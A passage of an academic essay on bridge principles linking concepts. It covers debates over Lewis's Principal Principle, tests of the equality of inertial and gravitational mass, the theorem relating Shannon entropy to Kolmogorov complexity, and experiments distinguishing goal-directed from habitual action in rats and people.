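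Jenann Ismael rejects a different step. In *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug*, she argues that people who use a theory of chance to form expectations shouldn't also suppose that it is true. Their evidence comes from the past, which on a Humean account doesn't settle which theory is true. They should therefore spread their credence over several theories and average the chances, weighted by that credence. Any credence they give to a future that would undermine a theory is credence they withhold from that theory. In *Undermining Undermined* (2001), John Roberts defends Humean chance in a similar spirit, without revising what we mean by chance. Ismael compares his version of the principle to the advice to follow the flow of traffic and never speed, which drivers can follow as long as the traffic stays within the limit.

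Averaging goes wrong in the world with two tosses. Suppose the first toss lands heads. The chance of heads is then either 1/2, if the second toss lands tails, or 1, if it lands heads. Let *q* be the woman's credence that the second toss will land heads, which must also be her credence that the chance is 1. Averaging the chances gives:

*q* = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1/2

The only solution is *q* = 1, so after seeing one head she would have to be certain of another. Pettigrew argued in 2015 that Ismael's rule has unacceptable consequences if chance reduces to patterns of events, and this seems to be one of them. Ismael could answer that theories of chance don't generally assign chances to entire histories, because more events might always follow. The example works only because the woman knows that history will end after the second toss. Nobody is in that position, but a rule for reasonable belief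 should presumably work for someone who was in it.

The New Principle avoids the absurd result, but it doesn't help her here either. If the chance is 1/2, the second toss will land tails, and if the chance is 1, it will land heads. The principle lets her divide her credence between these two theories however she likes.

### Why belief should follow chance

In 1999 Michael Strevens argued that nobody can justify a principle of this kind, because any attempt faces the same difficulties as attempts to justify induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. The most obvious defence, for example, is circular. It holds that people who match their credences to the chances will probably do well if they bet accordingly. But "probably" here means that the chance of doing well is high, which is a reason for confidence only if belief should follow chance.

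Lewis thought that only Humeans could explain the principle, and Hoefer (2007), in *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, claims to deduce it from a Humean account. Humeans have a useful starting point because they tie chances to what actually happens. Suppose a coin lands heads in 50 of its 100 tosses, so that its chance of heads is 1/2, and a man with a credence of 0.8 in heads pays 80p before each toss for a bet that pays £1 if it lands heads. He will pay £80 and get back £50, which follows by arithmetic without any appeal to what will probably happen. But this result concerns all 100 bets, and the man might want to bet on only one toss. The total bears on that toss only if he has no reason to think it unusual and treats every toss alike, which is close to what the principle was meant to justify. Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, denies that Humeans have an advantage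 here and rejects the claim that their opponents can give no coherent explanation of the principle.

Pettigrew judges credences by their accuracy. In his 2012 argument, which *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) sets out, credences are better the closer they are to the chances. It is a mistake to hold one set of credences if another would be closer to the chances whichever theory of chance were true.

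A coin's chance of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, and we assume that the true theory gives itself a chance of 1. A woman has a credence of 0.5 that the chance is 0.8, and a credence of 0.8 in heads. We can measure her distance from the chances by adding the squared differences for the two credences. If the chance of heads is 0.8, the ideal credences are 1 in that hypothesis and 0.8 in heads, so her distance is 0.5² + 0², or 0.25. If the chance is 0.5, the ideal credences are 0 and 0.5, so her distance is 0.5² + 0.3², or 0.34. Credences of 0.54 in the hypothesis and 0.66 in heads would reduce these distances to about 0.23 and 0.32. The only credences she can't improve in this way are those in which her credence in heads is the average of the two chances, weighted by her credences in the hypotheses. If those are equal, the average is again 0.65.

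So a preference for being close to the chances is enough to derive the whole averaging rule, at least if theories give themselves a chance of 1. But anyone who asks why belief should follow chance will also ask why it is good to be close to the chances. Pettigrew (2013), in *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle*, therefore offered another argument. It goes back to an assumption of James Joyce's that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, so that the ideal credence is 1 in whatever is true and 0 in whatever is false. A set of credences is now defective if some other set has a smaller expected error according to every possible chance function. If the chance of heads is *p* and a person's credence is *c*, her expected squared error is:

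*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her credence affects only the term (*c* − *p*)², which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. If she knows the chance, she minimises her expected error by matching it.

This argument has a better account of what makes a credence good, but it uses the chances to calculate the expected error. Someone who doubts that chance should guide her beliefs has no obvious reason to care about an average weighted by chance. The accuracy arguments derive the principle from premises that look weaker, but those premises still include the assumption that chance should guide belief in some way. So these arguments don't seem to me to answer Strevens's challenge.

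### Whether anyone can satisfy the principle

Lewis's principle would be a poor norm if nobody could satisfy it, but philosophers discussed it for decades before many of them checked whether anyone could. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, note that Lewis seems never to have written down an example of credences that satisfy the principle.

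One is easy to find if we can choose the chances to suit the credences. Suppose someone's credences in three possible worlds, *a*, *b* and *c*, are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Let *a* and *b* share a theory of chance on which their chances are 1/3 and 2/3, and let *c* have a theory on which *c*'s chance is 1. Given that the actual world is *a* or *b*, the person's credence in *a* is 1/7 divided by 3/7, or 1/3, which matches the chance.

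Making any given credences fit any given chances is harder. Wroński and colleagues do this by dividing the worlds more finely. A strip of 21 equal squares can represent the same credences, with 3 squares for *a*, 6 for *b* and 12 for *c*. Suppose one theory gives each world a chance of 1/3. We mark one square from each world as the cases where this theory is true. Each world then has 1/3 of the marked squares, so the credences given the theory match its chances. For another theory, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, we mark one new square from *a*, two from *b* and one from *c*. The remaining 14 squares are for other theories.

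With finitely many worlds, this works as long as no theory gives a positive chance to anything the person has zero credence in. With infinitely many worlds, the ratio of a chance to her credence must also have an upper limit.

The result also resolves an apparent contradiction. Some philosophers, including Lewis, had concluded that credences could not follow modest chances, while others seemed to have proved that they could follow any chances. Both were right about different cases. Wroński and colleagues show that credences can follow modest chances if the theories assign no chances to statements about which theory is true. We can meet this condition in the strip, where we are free to choose the squares where each theory is true, but not in the world with two tosses, because the tosses determine which theory is true. The proof shows that the old principle is consistent, but it doesn't remove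 the conflict with the frequency account.

Wroński and colleagues are more critical of admissibility, which they would drop from the principle. Suppose evidence is admissible only if it makes no difference to a person's credence in the outcome once she knows the chance. With a fair six-sided die, learning that the result is odd leaves the probability of a 4 or a 5 at 1/3. With a fair five-sided die, any evidence that rules out a result changes that probability, and the same is true of any prime number of equally likely cases. It would be strange if admissible evidence existed for 4,482 equally likely worlds but not for 4,481. Dropping the admissibility requirement would leave Lewis's original rule too weak, as Meacham showed, but Schwarz's version avoids this problem by matching credence to the conditional chance.

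A related dispute concerns the Principle of Indifference, roughly the claim that someone with no evidence should divide her credence equally among the possibilities. James Hawthorne and three co-authors argued that anyone who accepts the Principal Principle must accept this one too. They assumed that if a proposition *F* is irrelevant to *A* given the chance of *A*, then learning that *A* and *F* are either both true or both false is admissible. Suppose *A* is that a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads lands heads, and *F* is that it rains tomorrow in Addis Ababa. Learning that they are both true or both false leaves a credence of 0.8 in heads only if the credence in rain is exactly 0.5. In *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, Pettigrew rejects the assumption. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of rain and learns that the two propositions are both true or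 both false has obtained good evidence for heads, and her credence in heads should rise to about 0.97. He also shows that a person can satisfy a version of the Principal Principle while having a credence other than 0.5 that a piece of uranium will decay in the next hour. Wroński and colleagues' example, in which three worlds have credences of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, supports him, because no combination of those worlds has a credence of 0.5. Hawthorne and his co-authors could reply that the example violates their assumption about admissibility, but then their conclusion depends on that assumption and not on the Principal Principle alone.

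After more than forty years of criticism, people who use the Principal Principle can predict when the original version will fail. It fails when their evidence is inadmissible and, on many Humean accounts, when the outcome would change the chance itself. The amended version covers both cases. They still can't give a reason for following it that would persuade someone who doesn't think chances should guide credences at all, but a statistician doesn't need such a reason to calculate how strongly eight heads in ten tosses support a hypothesis about a coin.

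## Mass and information: a measured law and a proved theorem

The Principal Principle is a norm, but other kinds of bridge principles can have firmer support. Physicists have measured the connection between two concepts of mass very precisely, and mathematicians have proved a connection between two concepts of information.

### Two kinds of mass

Inertial mass is a body's resistance to acceleration. A loaded trolley has more of it than an empty one, so it needs a harder push to start moving, even on a level floor. Gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body, which is why the loaded trolley is also harder to lift.

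Let *m* be a body's inertial mass and *μ* its gravitational mass. By Newton's second law, a force *F* gives the body an acceleration *a* such that:

*F = ma*

By the law of gravitation, the Earth pulls on the body with a force:

*F = GMμ/r²*

Here *G* is a constant of nature, *M* is the Earth's mass and *r* is the distance to the Earth's centre. If no other force acts on the body, the two expressions are equal, and so:

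*a = (μ/m) × GM/r²*

The last part of this is the same for everything at the same place. Two bodies therefore fall equally fast only if they have the same ratio of gravitational to inertial mass. Gravity pulls much harder on a cannonball than on a marble, but the cannonball is harder to accelerate by the same factor, so the two fall equally fast. Physicists choose units that make the ratio 1 and say that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, but they test whether the ratio is the same for every material.

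A body's weight didn't have to be proportional to its quantity of matter. Newton pointed out that magnetic attraction isn't, because magnets attract some bodies more than others, and most bodies not at all.

### Testing the law

Pendulums are convenient for comparing how bodies fall because small differences build up over many swings. Newton, in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, proved that for pendulums of equal length, the quantity of matter in the bob is proportional to its weight multiplied by the square of the time it takes to swing. If two bobs have the same weight and swing in the same time, they also have the same inertial mass.

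In Book III of the *Principia*, Newton describes how he took two equal round wooden boxes, filled one with wood, and hung the same weight of gold in the middle of the other. He suspended both from 11-foot threads. Because the boxes had the same shape, the air slowed them equally. They swung together for a long time, and so did boxes containing silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat. Newton thought he would have noticed a difference in mass of less than one part in a thousand. That is plausible, because a difference of that size would change the time of a swing by one part in two thousand, and after 100 swings the boxes would be a twentieth of a swing apart.

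Newton also used Jupiter's moons to check that the law holds beyond the Earth. He calculated that if the Sun's gravity accelerated a moon a thousandth more than it accelerated Jupiter, the centre of the moon's orbit would shift by a fifth of the distance between Jupiter and its outermost known moon. Astronomers would have seen this easily, but the orbits were centred on Jupiter.

Around 1890 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös replaced the pendulum with a torsion balance, a rod hanging from a thin fibre with a weight at each end. Gravity pulls each weight towards the Earth in proportion to its gravitational mass. The Earth's rotation also tends to throw each weight slightly outwards, in proportion to its inertial mass. If the weights were made of materials with different ratios of gravitational to inertial mass, the combined forces on them would point in slightly different directions and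 twist the fibre. Eötvös first put platinum on both sides to learn how the balance behaved when there was no difference to detect. *Relevance of the weak equivalence principle and experiments to test it* (2017) explains that the torsion balance was much better than a pendulum because parallel forces on the two weights don't twist the fibre, even if one force is larger, so most disturbances cancel out.

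According to *Roland Eotvos* (2020), Eotvos's first experiments were accurate to one part in 20 million, and those of 1906 to 1909 to one part in 200 million. In 1986 Ephraim Fischbach and colleagues reanalysed his data and found what looked like a tiny effect that depended on the material. Other physicists then ran a new series of experiments and found no such effect.

Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, report the final result of a test in space of whether two materials fall at the same rate. From 2016 to 2018 their satellite orbited the Earth carrying two hollow cylinders, a platinum alloy one inside a titanium alloy one. Anything in orbit is constantly falling, so the team could compare the cylinders for days at a time. Electrodes kept the cylinders in place, and if one material had fallen faster, the electrodes would have had to apply a different force to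 it. In many runs the satellite spun, so that a real difference would have repeated at a known frequency.

The measure they used is roughly the difference between the two accelerations as a fraction of their average. They found it to be:

(−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵

The first error is statistical. The second is an upper limit on other errors, mainly from changes in temperature. Zero is well within the range, so the experiment found no difference between titanium and platinum. If the accelerations of two falling bodies differed by one part in 10¹⁵, one would be ahead by about a hundredth of the width of an atom after a kilometre.

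Two checks make this null result more convincing. A second pair of cylinders, both platinum, also showed no difference, which suggests that an instrument error wasn't masking an effect. Touboul and colleagues also had to remove short jolts from the data, probably caused by crackling in the satellite's insulation. To make sure that they weren't removing a real effect as well, they added artificial signals to the data and confirmed that they could still measure those signals correctly.

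| Test | Method | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, 1687 | Pendulums | 10⁻³ |
| Bessel, 1830 | Pendulums | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Eötvös, 1890 | Torsion balance | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Eötvös, 1909 | Torsion balance | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Schlamminger and colleagues, 2008 | Torsion balance | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| MICROSCOPE, 2022 | Satellite | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

### From coincidence to consequence

In Newton's physics, the constant ratio of gravitational to inertial mass is a coincidence. His laws of motion and gravitation would make just as much sense if gold fell faster than wood.

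Einstein thought there was a reason for it. Suppose a woman in a windowless room drops a gold ball and a wooden ball from the same height, and they reach the floor together. The room could be on the Earth, or it could be in a rocket far from any planet, accelerating at the rate at which things fall on the Earth. In the rocket, nothing pushes or pulls on the balls once she lets go, so the floor catches up with both at the same moment, whatever they are made of. In 1907 Einstein assumed that the two situations are physically equivalent. If that is right, the balls must land together on the Earth too.

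He built general relativity, his theory of gravity, on this idea. In that theory, mass curves space and time, and a freely falling body follows a path that depends only on the curvature and on its initial position and velocity, not on what it is made of. The theory has no separate gravitational mass that could fail to match the inertial mass.

This explanation is somewhat circular, because Einstein assumed equal fall from the start. But the assumption also led him to predict that gravity bends light and makes clocks run at different rates. These predictions could have turned out to be false, but experiments confirmed them.

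The law is still empirical. If titanium and platinum fell at different rates, that would be strong evidence against general relativity. Physicists have some reason to keep testing the law, because general relativity isn't a quantum theory, and several attempts to extend it, including string theory, allow for new particles that would make different materials fall at very slightly different rates. Touboul and colleagues think an improved satellite could test the law to a precision of 10⁻¹⁷.

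### Two measures of information

In 1948 Claude Shannon defined entropy as a measure of the information produced by a source, meaning anything that sends messages with certain probabilities. If message *x* has probability *f(x)*, the entropy is:

*H* = sum over all *x* of *f(x)* × log₂(1/*f(x)*)

Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. The entropy of its reports is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3, or 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of binary digits per report under the best code, which is 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each report ends. Shannon proved that no code of this kind can have an average length below the entropy, and that the best one is never more than one bit above it.

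Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the possible messages. If a sender and receiver agree that the only possible messages are the full texts of two particular novels, one bit is enough to choose between them, however long the novels are.

Kolmogorov complexity is a property of a single string of symbols. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each developed the idea in the 1960s. The complexity of a string *x*, written *K(x)*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints *x* and then stops. Kolmogorov thought probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he didn't see how to use them to measure the information in a novel.

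The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. But a program in one language will run in another if we add a translator, and the translator has the same length whatever the string is. So changing the language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount. This amount can be much larger than the complexity of a short string, so the measure is only really informative for long ones.

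### The theorem

The two measures are connected by averaging. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the theorem as follows:

0 ≤ (expected value of *K(x)*) − *H* ≤ *K(f)* + *c*

The expected value is the average complexity of the source's messages, weighted by their probabilities. *K(f)* is the length of the shortest program that calculates those probabilities, and *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The theorem assumes the distribution is computable, meaning some program can calculate the probability of any message as accurately as we like.

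The lower limit holds because the shortest programs are a code for the messages, and Grünwald and Vitányi define programs so that none is the beginning of another. Shannon's result therefore applies to these programs, and their average length can't be less than the entropy.

For the upper limit, we can write a two-part program for any message. The first part calculates the probabilities and uses them to construct an efficient code like the weather station's. The second part is the code word for the message. The first part takes about *K(f)* bits, and the second takes *H* bits on average, give or take a small constant. The shortest program for the message can't be longer than this one.

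Suppose someone tosses a fair coin a million times and writes 0 for heads and 1 for tails. The entropy of this source is a million bits. Every string is equally likely, so the distribution is very simple and a short program can calculate it. By the theorem, the average complexity of the strings is a million bits or very slightly more.

If the coin lands heads every time, the string is a million zeros. A program can print it using about 29 bits to specify the number one million, plus a fixed instruction to print that many zeros. This string has the same probability as any other, but its complexity is far less than a million bits. The first million binary digits of π are another exception, although this isn't obvious from looking at them.

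Such strings are too rare to affect the average much. There are few short programs, so few strings can have one. Fewer than one string in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

Anyone who saw a million zeros would suspect that the coin had two heads. A two-headed coin has zero entropy, and the only string it can produce has very low complexity, so the two measures would again be close.

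They can also be far apart on average. Suppose a source always sends the same million-bit string, and the string has no pattern that a program could exploit. The entropy is zero, because the receiver learns nothing, but the expected complexity is about a million bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a program that calculates the probabilities can also be used to find the string, so *K(f)* is about a million bits as well. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) summarises the theorem as saying that entropy equals expected complexity to within an additive constant. This is correct for any given distribution, but here the constant is so large that the theorem is almost useless.

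### Comparing the two

The first of the three questions for judging a bridge principle is whether we can identify each part without assuming the other. Both cases do well on this. An astronaut can measure a body's inertial mass by attaching it to a spring and timing its oscillations, without weighing it. Entropy is defined without reference to what the messages contain, and complexity without reference to where a string came from.

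Complexity and entropy can be defined but are often hard to measure. No program can work out the complexity of every string. If we find a program that outputs a string, we know that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but in general we can't rule out a shorter program. Entropy is easy to calculate from the probabilities, but we often don't know them. Mathematicians have still proved how entropy and complexity are related, whereas physicists, who can measure both kinds of mass, can't prove that they will always agree.

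The second question concerns exceptions. Nobody has found a material that breaks the law of equal fall. But the law applies only when no force other than gravity acts on the body, so a defender could blame any discrepancy on an unknown force. Touboul and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between their cylinders could have come from a new force rather than from gravity. Such a force ought to have other effects that physicists could look for, so this defence can't be used indefinitely. The theorem does better, because as a statement about averages it has no exceptions. Individual strings that depart from the average are rare, and the proof lets us calculate how rare they are.

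A repeatable difference in how two materials fall would show the mass principle to be false. Newton's rule was to treat a well-supported generalisation as true or very nearly true until new observations make it more exact or reveal exceptions. No observation could refute the information theorem, but it might not apply to a given case. For example, it may not help someone who wants to know how much information a particular novel contains, because there may be no probability distribution that the novel came from.

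## Animal learning: goal-directed action as the joint use of knowledge and value

Newell's principle of rationality is hard to test because observers usually infer both an agent's knowledge and its goals from what it does. Psychologists who study learning in rats avoid this problem by changing what a rat wants, or what its actions bring about, and then checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

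Their experiments rely on a criterion from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, an action is goal-directed if it results from combining knowledge of what the action causes with the current value of that outcome. A rat's lever press for food is therefore goal-directed only if the rat wants the food at the time. A habit, by contrast, is an action that the surroundings trigger whether or not the animal still wants the result.

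This is a definition, so nobody could discover a goal-directed action that involved no knowledge of the world. The rat needs to know only that pressing this lever produces this food. But the definition is stricter than one based on how well the pursuit of an outcome explains behaviour. If a rat pressed a lever out of habit, an observer could still predict its presses quite well by assuming that it was after food, at least until something changed. Whether a particular action meets the definition is an empirical question, and experimenters have two ways to answer it.

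### Devaluing the outcome

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, and later paired the pellets with illness. They then gave the rats the lever again, but no pellets. If the rats had pressed because they wanted pellets and knew that pressing produced them, they should now press less.

A later experiment, in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, shows the steps in more detail. For three days after lever training ended, the experimenters gave the rats 40 free pellets a day. After each session they injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other with harmless salt water. The next day both groups had ten minutes with a lever that produced nothing. A day later, the experimenters made the lever deliver pellets again for 15 minutes to check that the first group no longer wanted them.

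The ten minutes without pellets matter most because they keep the rat from experiencing a press followed by a pellet it dislikes. It will therefore press less only if it combines two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat could press less just because its earlier presses had produced something disgusting, without having known beforehand what the lever would do.

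In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats ate far fewer pellets after the nausea treatment, but in a test without food they pressed the lever as much as untreated rats. Once the lever produced pellets again, they pressed less than the untreated rats. So the treated rats disliked the pellets, but this didn't affect their pressing until they encountered the pellets again.

Experimenters also have to make sure that the rat has learned the outcome's new value. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. When the rats were then made thirsty, they did more of the action that produced the sugar solution only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. An experimenter who skipped that step might wrongly conclude that the rats were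 acting out of habit.

### Degrading the contingency

A rat can pass the devaluation test without knowing that its presses cause anything. It might approach the lever just because it associates the lever with food, and lose interest when the food is no longer appealing. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* mentions a similar worry about rats navigating mazes. The contingency test addresses this problem by changing what the action does while leaving the food as attractive as before.

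Psychologists measure the contingency between an action and an outcome as:

*ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)*

Suppose food arrives in 60 per cent of the seconds in which a rat presses a lever, and never otherwise. Then *ΔP* is 0.6. If the experimenter also starts delivering food in 60 per cent of the other seconds, *ΔP* falls to 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a process that only strengthened rewarded actions would keep the rat pressing. A rat that tracks what its presses cause should press less.

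The two tests can give different results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to a degraded contingency but not to devaluation. One possible reason is that a rat can respond to devaluation using what it already knows about the lever, but must learn something new when the contingency changes. If so, the "knowledge" in the criterion covers at least two abilities.

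### Habits in rats and mice

After moderate training, rats usually press a lever less for food that has lost its value. In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much more training kept pressing. The standard explanation is that repetition strengthens a link between the surroundings and pressing until pressing no longer depends on the outcome.

Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Longer training also gives rats more experience of eating the food while hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever while hungry, and some then had a chance to eat the pellets when they weren't hungry. This reduced later pressing after brief training but not after longer training. A second experiment traced the difference to how often the rats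 had eaten the pellets while hungry, not to the amount of lever training. Perhaps the rats had come to value the pellets so firmly that eating them a few times when not hungry couldn't change this. If so, they were still pressing for something they valued. This explanation is less plausible when the food has made the rats ill and they refuse to eat it.

Lesions provide better evidence that there are two kinds of control. In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found that damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of a rat's frontal cortex, removed goal-directed control and spared habits, while damage to the infralimbic cortex, another part, did the reverse. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* notes that researchers associate the prelimbic cortex with goal-directed behaviour and the infralimbic cortex with habits. Because infralimbic damage makes overtrained rats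 more flexible, we can't explain both results by saying that damage simply makes rats worse at anything difficult.

Other experiments are consistent with this account. In *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, rats with a severed connection between the prelimbic cortex and part of the thalamus learned to press as readily as other rats, but devaluation affected their pressing less (*p* = 0.026). When Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, switched off the infralimbic cortex in mice at the moment of each habitual press, the mice became sensitive again to changes in what pressing did.

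An animal can press a lever out of habit in one setting and for a goal in another. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, mice pressed a lever for food in two settings. Food depended on how much they pressed in the first setting and mainly on how much time had passed in the second. Healthy mice pressed less for devalued food only in the first setting, though the evidence for a difference between settings was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Mice with damage to the premotor cortex pressed as much for devalued food as for valued food in both settings, even though they ate normally.

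Animals acting out of habit don't seem to have forgotten what their actions do. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes rats that had pressed a lever for so long that devaluing the pellets it produced no longer reduced their pressing. Some of these rats then had a single session in which the lever unexpectedly produced a different kind of pellet. When the experimenters later devalued the original pellets, the rats that had been through this session pressed less. The session included none of the original pellets, so the rats must still have known from their earlier training that the lever produced them. An animal can therefore have the knowledge and the value that the criterion requires and still act out of habit, because it doesn't use them to decide what to do.

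### Trying to produce habits in people

Psychologists have had great difficulty creating human habits in the laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The people trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack.

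de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five experiments that failed to show any such effect, including two close replications of Tricomi's. In the experiment with shocks, for example, people pressed pedals to protect each wrist. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, responses to the signal for that side fell by 74 per cent and responses to the other by only 2 per cent. More training didn't significantly change this.

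| Task | People | Amount of training compared | Did more training weaken the effect of devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No (*p* = 0.19) |
| Avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No (*p* = 0.06) |
| Earn points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | No (*p* = 0.21) |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | No |
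| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | No |

The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the group with the most training was no less sensitive to devaluation than the group with the least.

Two later replications of Tricomi's experiment, one of them across several laboratories, also found that extra training made no difference. Even with only one day's training, most people hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation. The researchers suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training has no effect.

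Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of those people simply still wanted the snack. Their study replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds worth money, and after training told people that one of the two would now reduce their winnings. Of the 107 people, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing. The other 36 adjusted less, and they also rated the devalued prize as less unpleasant. Overtrained people were, if anything, more likely to adjust (40 of 52, compared with 31 of 55 after minimal training). This is hard to explain if the task produces habits almost at once.

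Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed data from the two replications and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen least tended to change their pressing least. But the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.28, so lingering appetite can't account for much of the variation between people. An announcement about losing money might also make people stop and think in a way that a full stomach doesn't. The 2026 experiment therefore makes the fast-habit explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

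Molinero and colleagues used the contingency test instead, in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 people. During training, pressing a key produced coins 60 per cent of the time and not pressing produced none. In the test, not pressing produced coins 90 per cent of the time, so *ΔP* fell from 0.6 to −0.3. Over a two-minute block, pressing every second would earn about 72 rewards and never pressing about 108. In the first experiment, people slowed from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second for a signal they had practised for 24 blocks, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for one they had practised for only six. There was no overtraining effect in any of the three experiments.

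Participants who kept pressing in the test tended to believe that pressing still produced coins. Molinero and colleagues conclude that these participants were pursuing a goal based on a mistaken belief. That may be right, but a strong habit could also have caused the mistaken belief. Participants could discover that coins arrived without pressing only if they stopped pressing for a while, and those with a strong habit would do that less often.

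People may form habits in these experiments but easily override them. Oh and Collins tested this in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) with a task that made close attention difficult. People first learned which keys moved an orange figure through a maze, over either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned the rules for a blue figure, which swapped the correct keys for two of the maze's arms. In the final test, the two figures appeared in random order, and people could correct their mistakes. The group with more training showed a stronger bias towards the orange figure's keys in responses made about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the choice appeared. The difference between the groups had largely gone by two to three seconds.

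This is good evidence that practice strengthens a tendency which people then correct. But the outcome kept its value throughout, so the evidence doesn't show that overtrained people will work for something they no longer want.

### Model-based and model-free control

Researchers in computational neuroscience explain the distinction between goals and habits using two methods of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result:

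*new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)*

The difference between the reward and the old value is the prediction error, and *α* determines how quickly the learner responds to it. Suppose an action has a value of 0.5 and *α* is 0.2. A reward of 1 raises the value to 0.6, and no reward lowers it to 0.4. The learner keeps no record of what the reward was or how the action led to it, so if the reward loses its value, the learner will keep choosing the action until enough new experience has lowered the action's value.

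A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out the action's value when choosing. If an outcome loses its value, the learner can change its choice immediately, as a goal-directed rat does.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to separate these methods (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). On each trial a person chooses between two Tibetan characters. Each character leads to a particular coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other screen 30 per cent of the time. The person then makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

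The useful trials are those in which the person wins after the less common screen appears. A model-free learner is then more likely to choose the same character again, because that choice led to a reward. A model-based learner is more likely to choose the other character, because that one usually leads to the screen where the reward was.

| Last trial | Model-free prediction | Model-based prediction |
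|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues measured both patterns at once with a logistic regression. One way to write it is:

*log odds of repeating = b₀ + b₁R + b₂T + b₃RT*

Here *R* is 1 after a reward and −1 otherwise, and *T* is 1 after the usual screen and −1 after the unusual one. A purely model-free learner would have a positive *b₁* and a *b₃* of zero. A purely model-based learner would have a *b₁* of zero and a positive *b₃*, because *RT* is 1 in exactly the two cases where such a learner is predicted to repeat its choice. The constant *b₀* captures a general tendency to repeat the same choice.

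Seventeen people each did 201 trials, and on average both effects were clearly present (*p* < 10⁻⁸ for reward and *p* < 0.00005 for the interaction). The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 people and the interaction was reliably positive in ten, with seven people showing both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two methods, the median weight was 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based.

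They also scanned people's brains during the task. Prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, reflected both methods, not just the model-free one as they had expected. These signals were more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. So the brain may not run the two methods as separate systems, even if they are distinct in theory.

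The task is a questionable measure of planning ability, because planning hardly improves results. In the simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, model-based learners did no better on it than others. One reason may be the task's probabilities. The chance of winning from any second choice stays between 0.25 and 0.75, and each character leads to its usual screen only 70 per cent of the time. Choosing the better character can therefore improve the chance of winning by at most (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.2, and usually by much less. Someone who could plan perfectly well might reasonably not bother. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* compares the original task with a later version in which planning brings more reward.

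A high score is also imperfect evidence of planning, because a person could in principle produce the model-based pattern by memorising the rule "after a win on the unusual screen, switch", without working out where either character leads.

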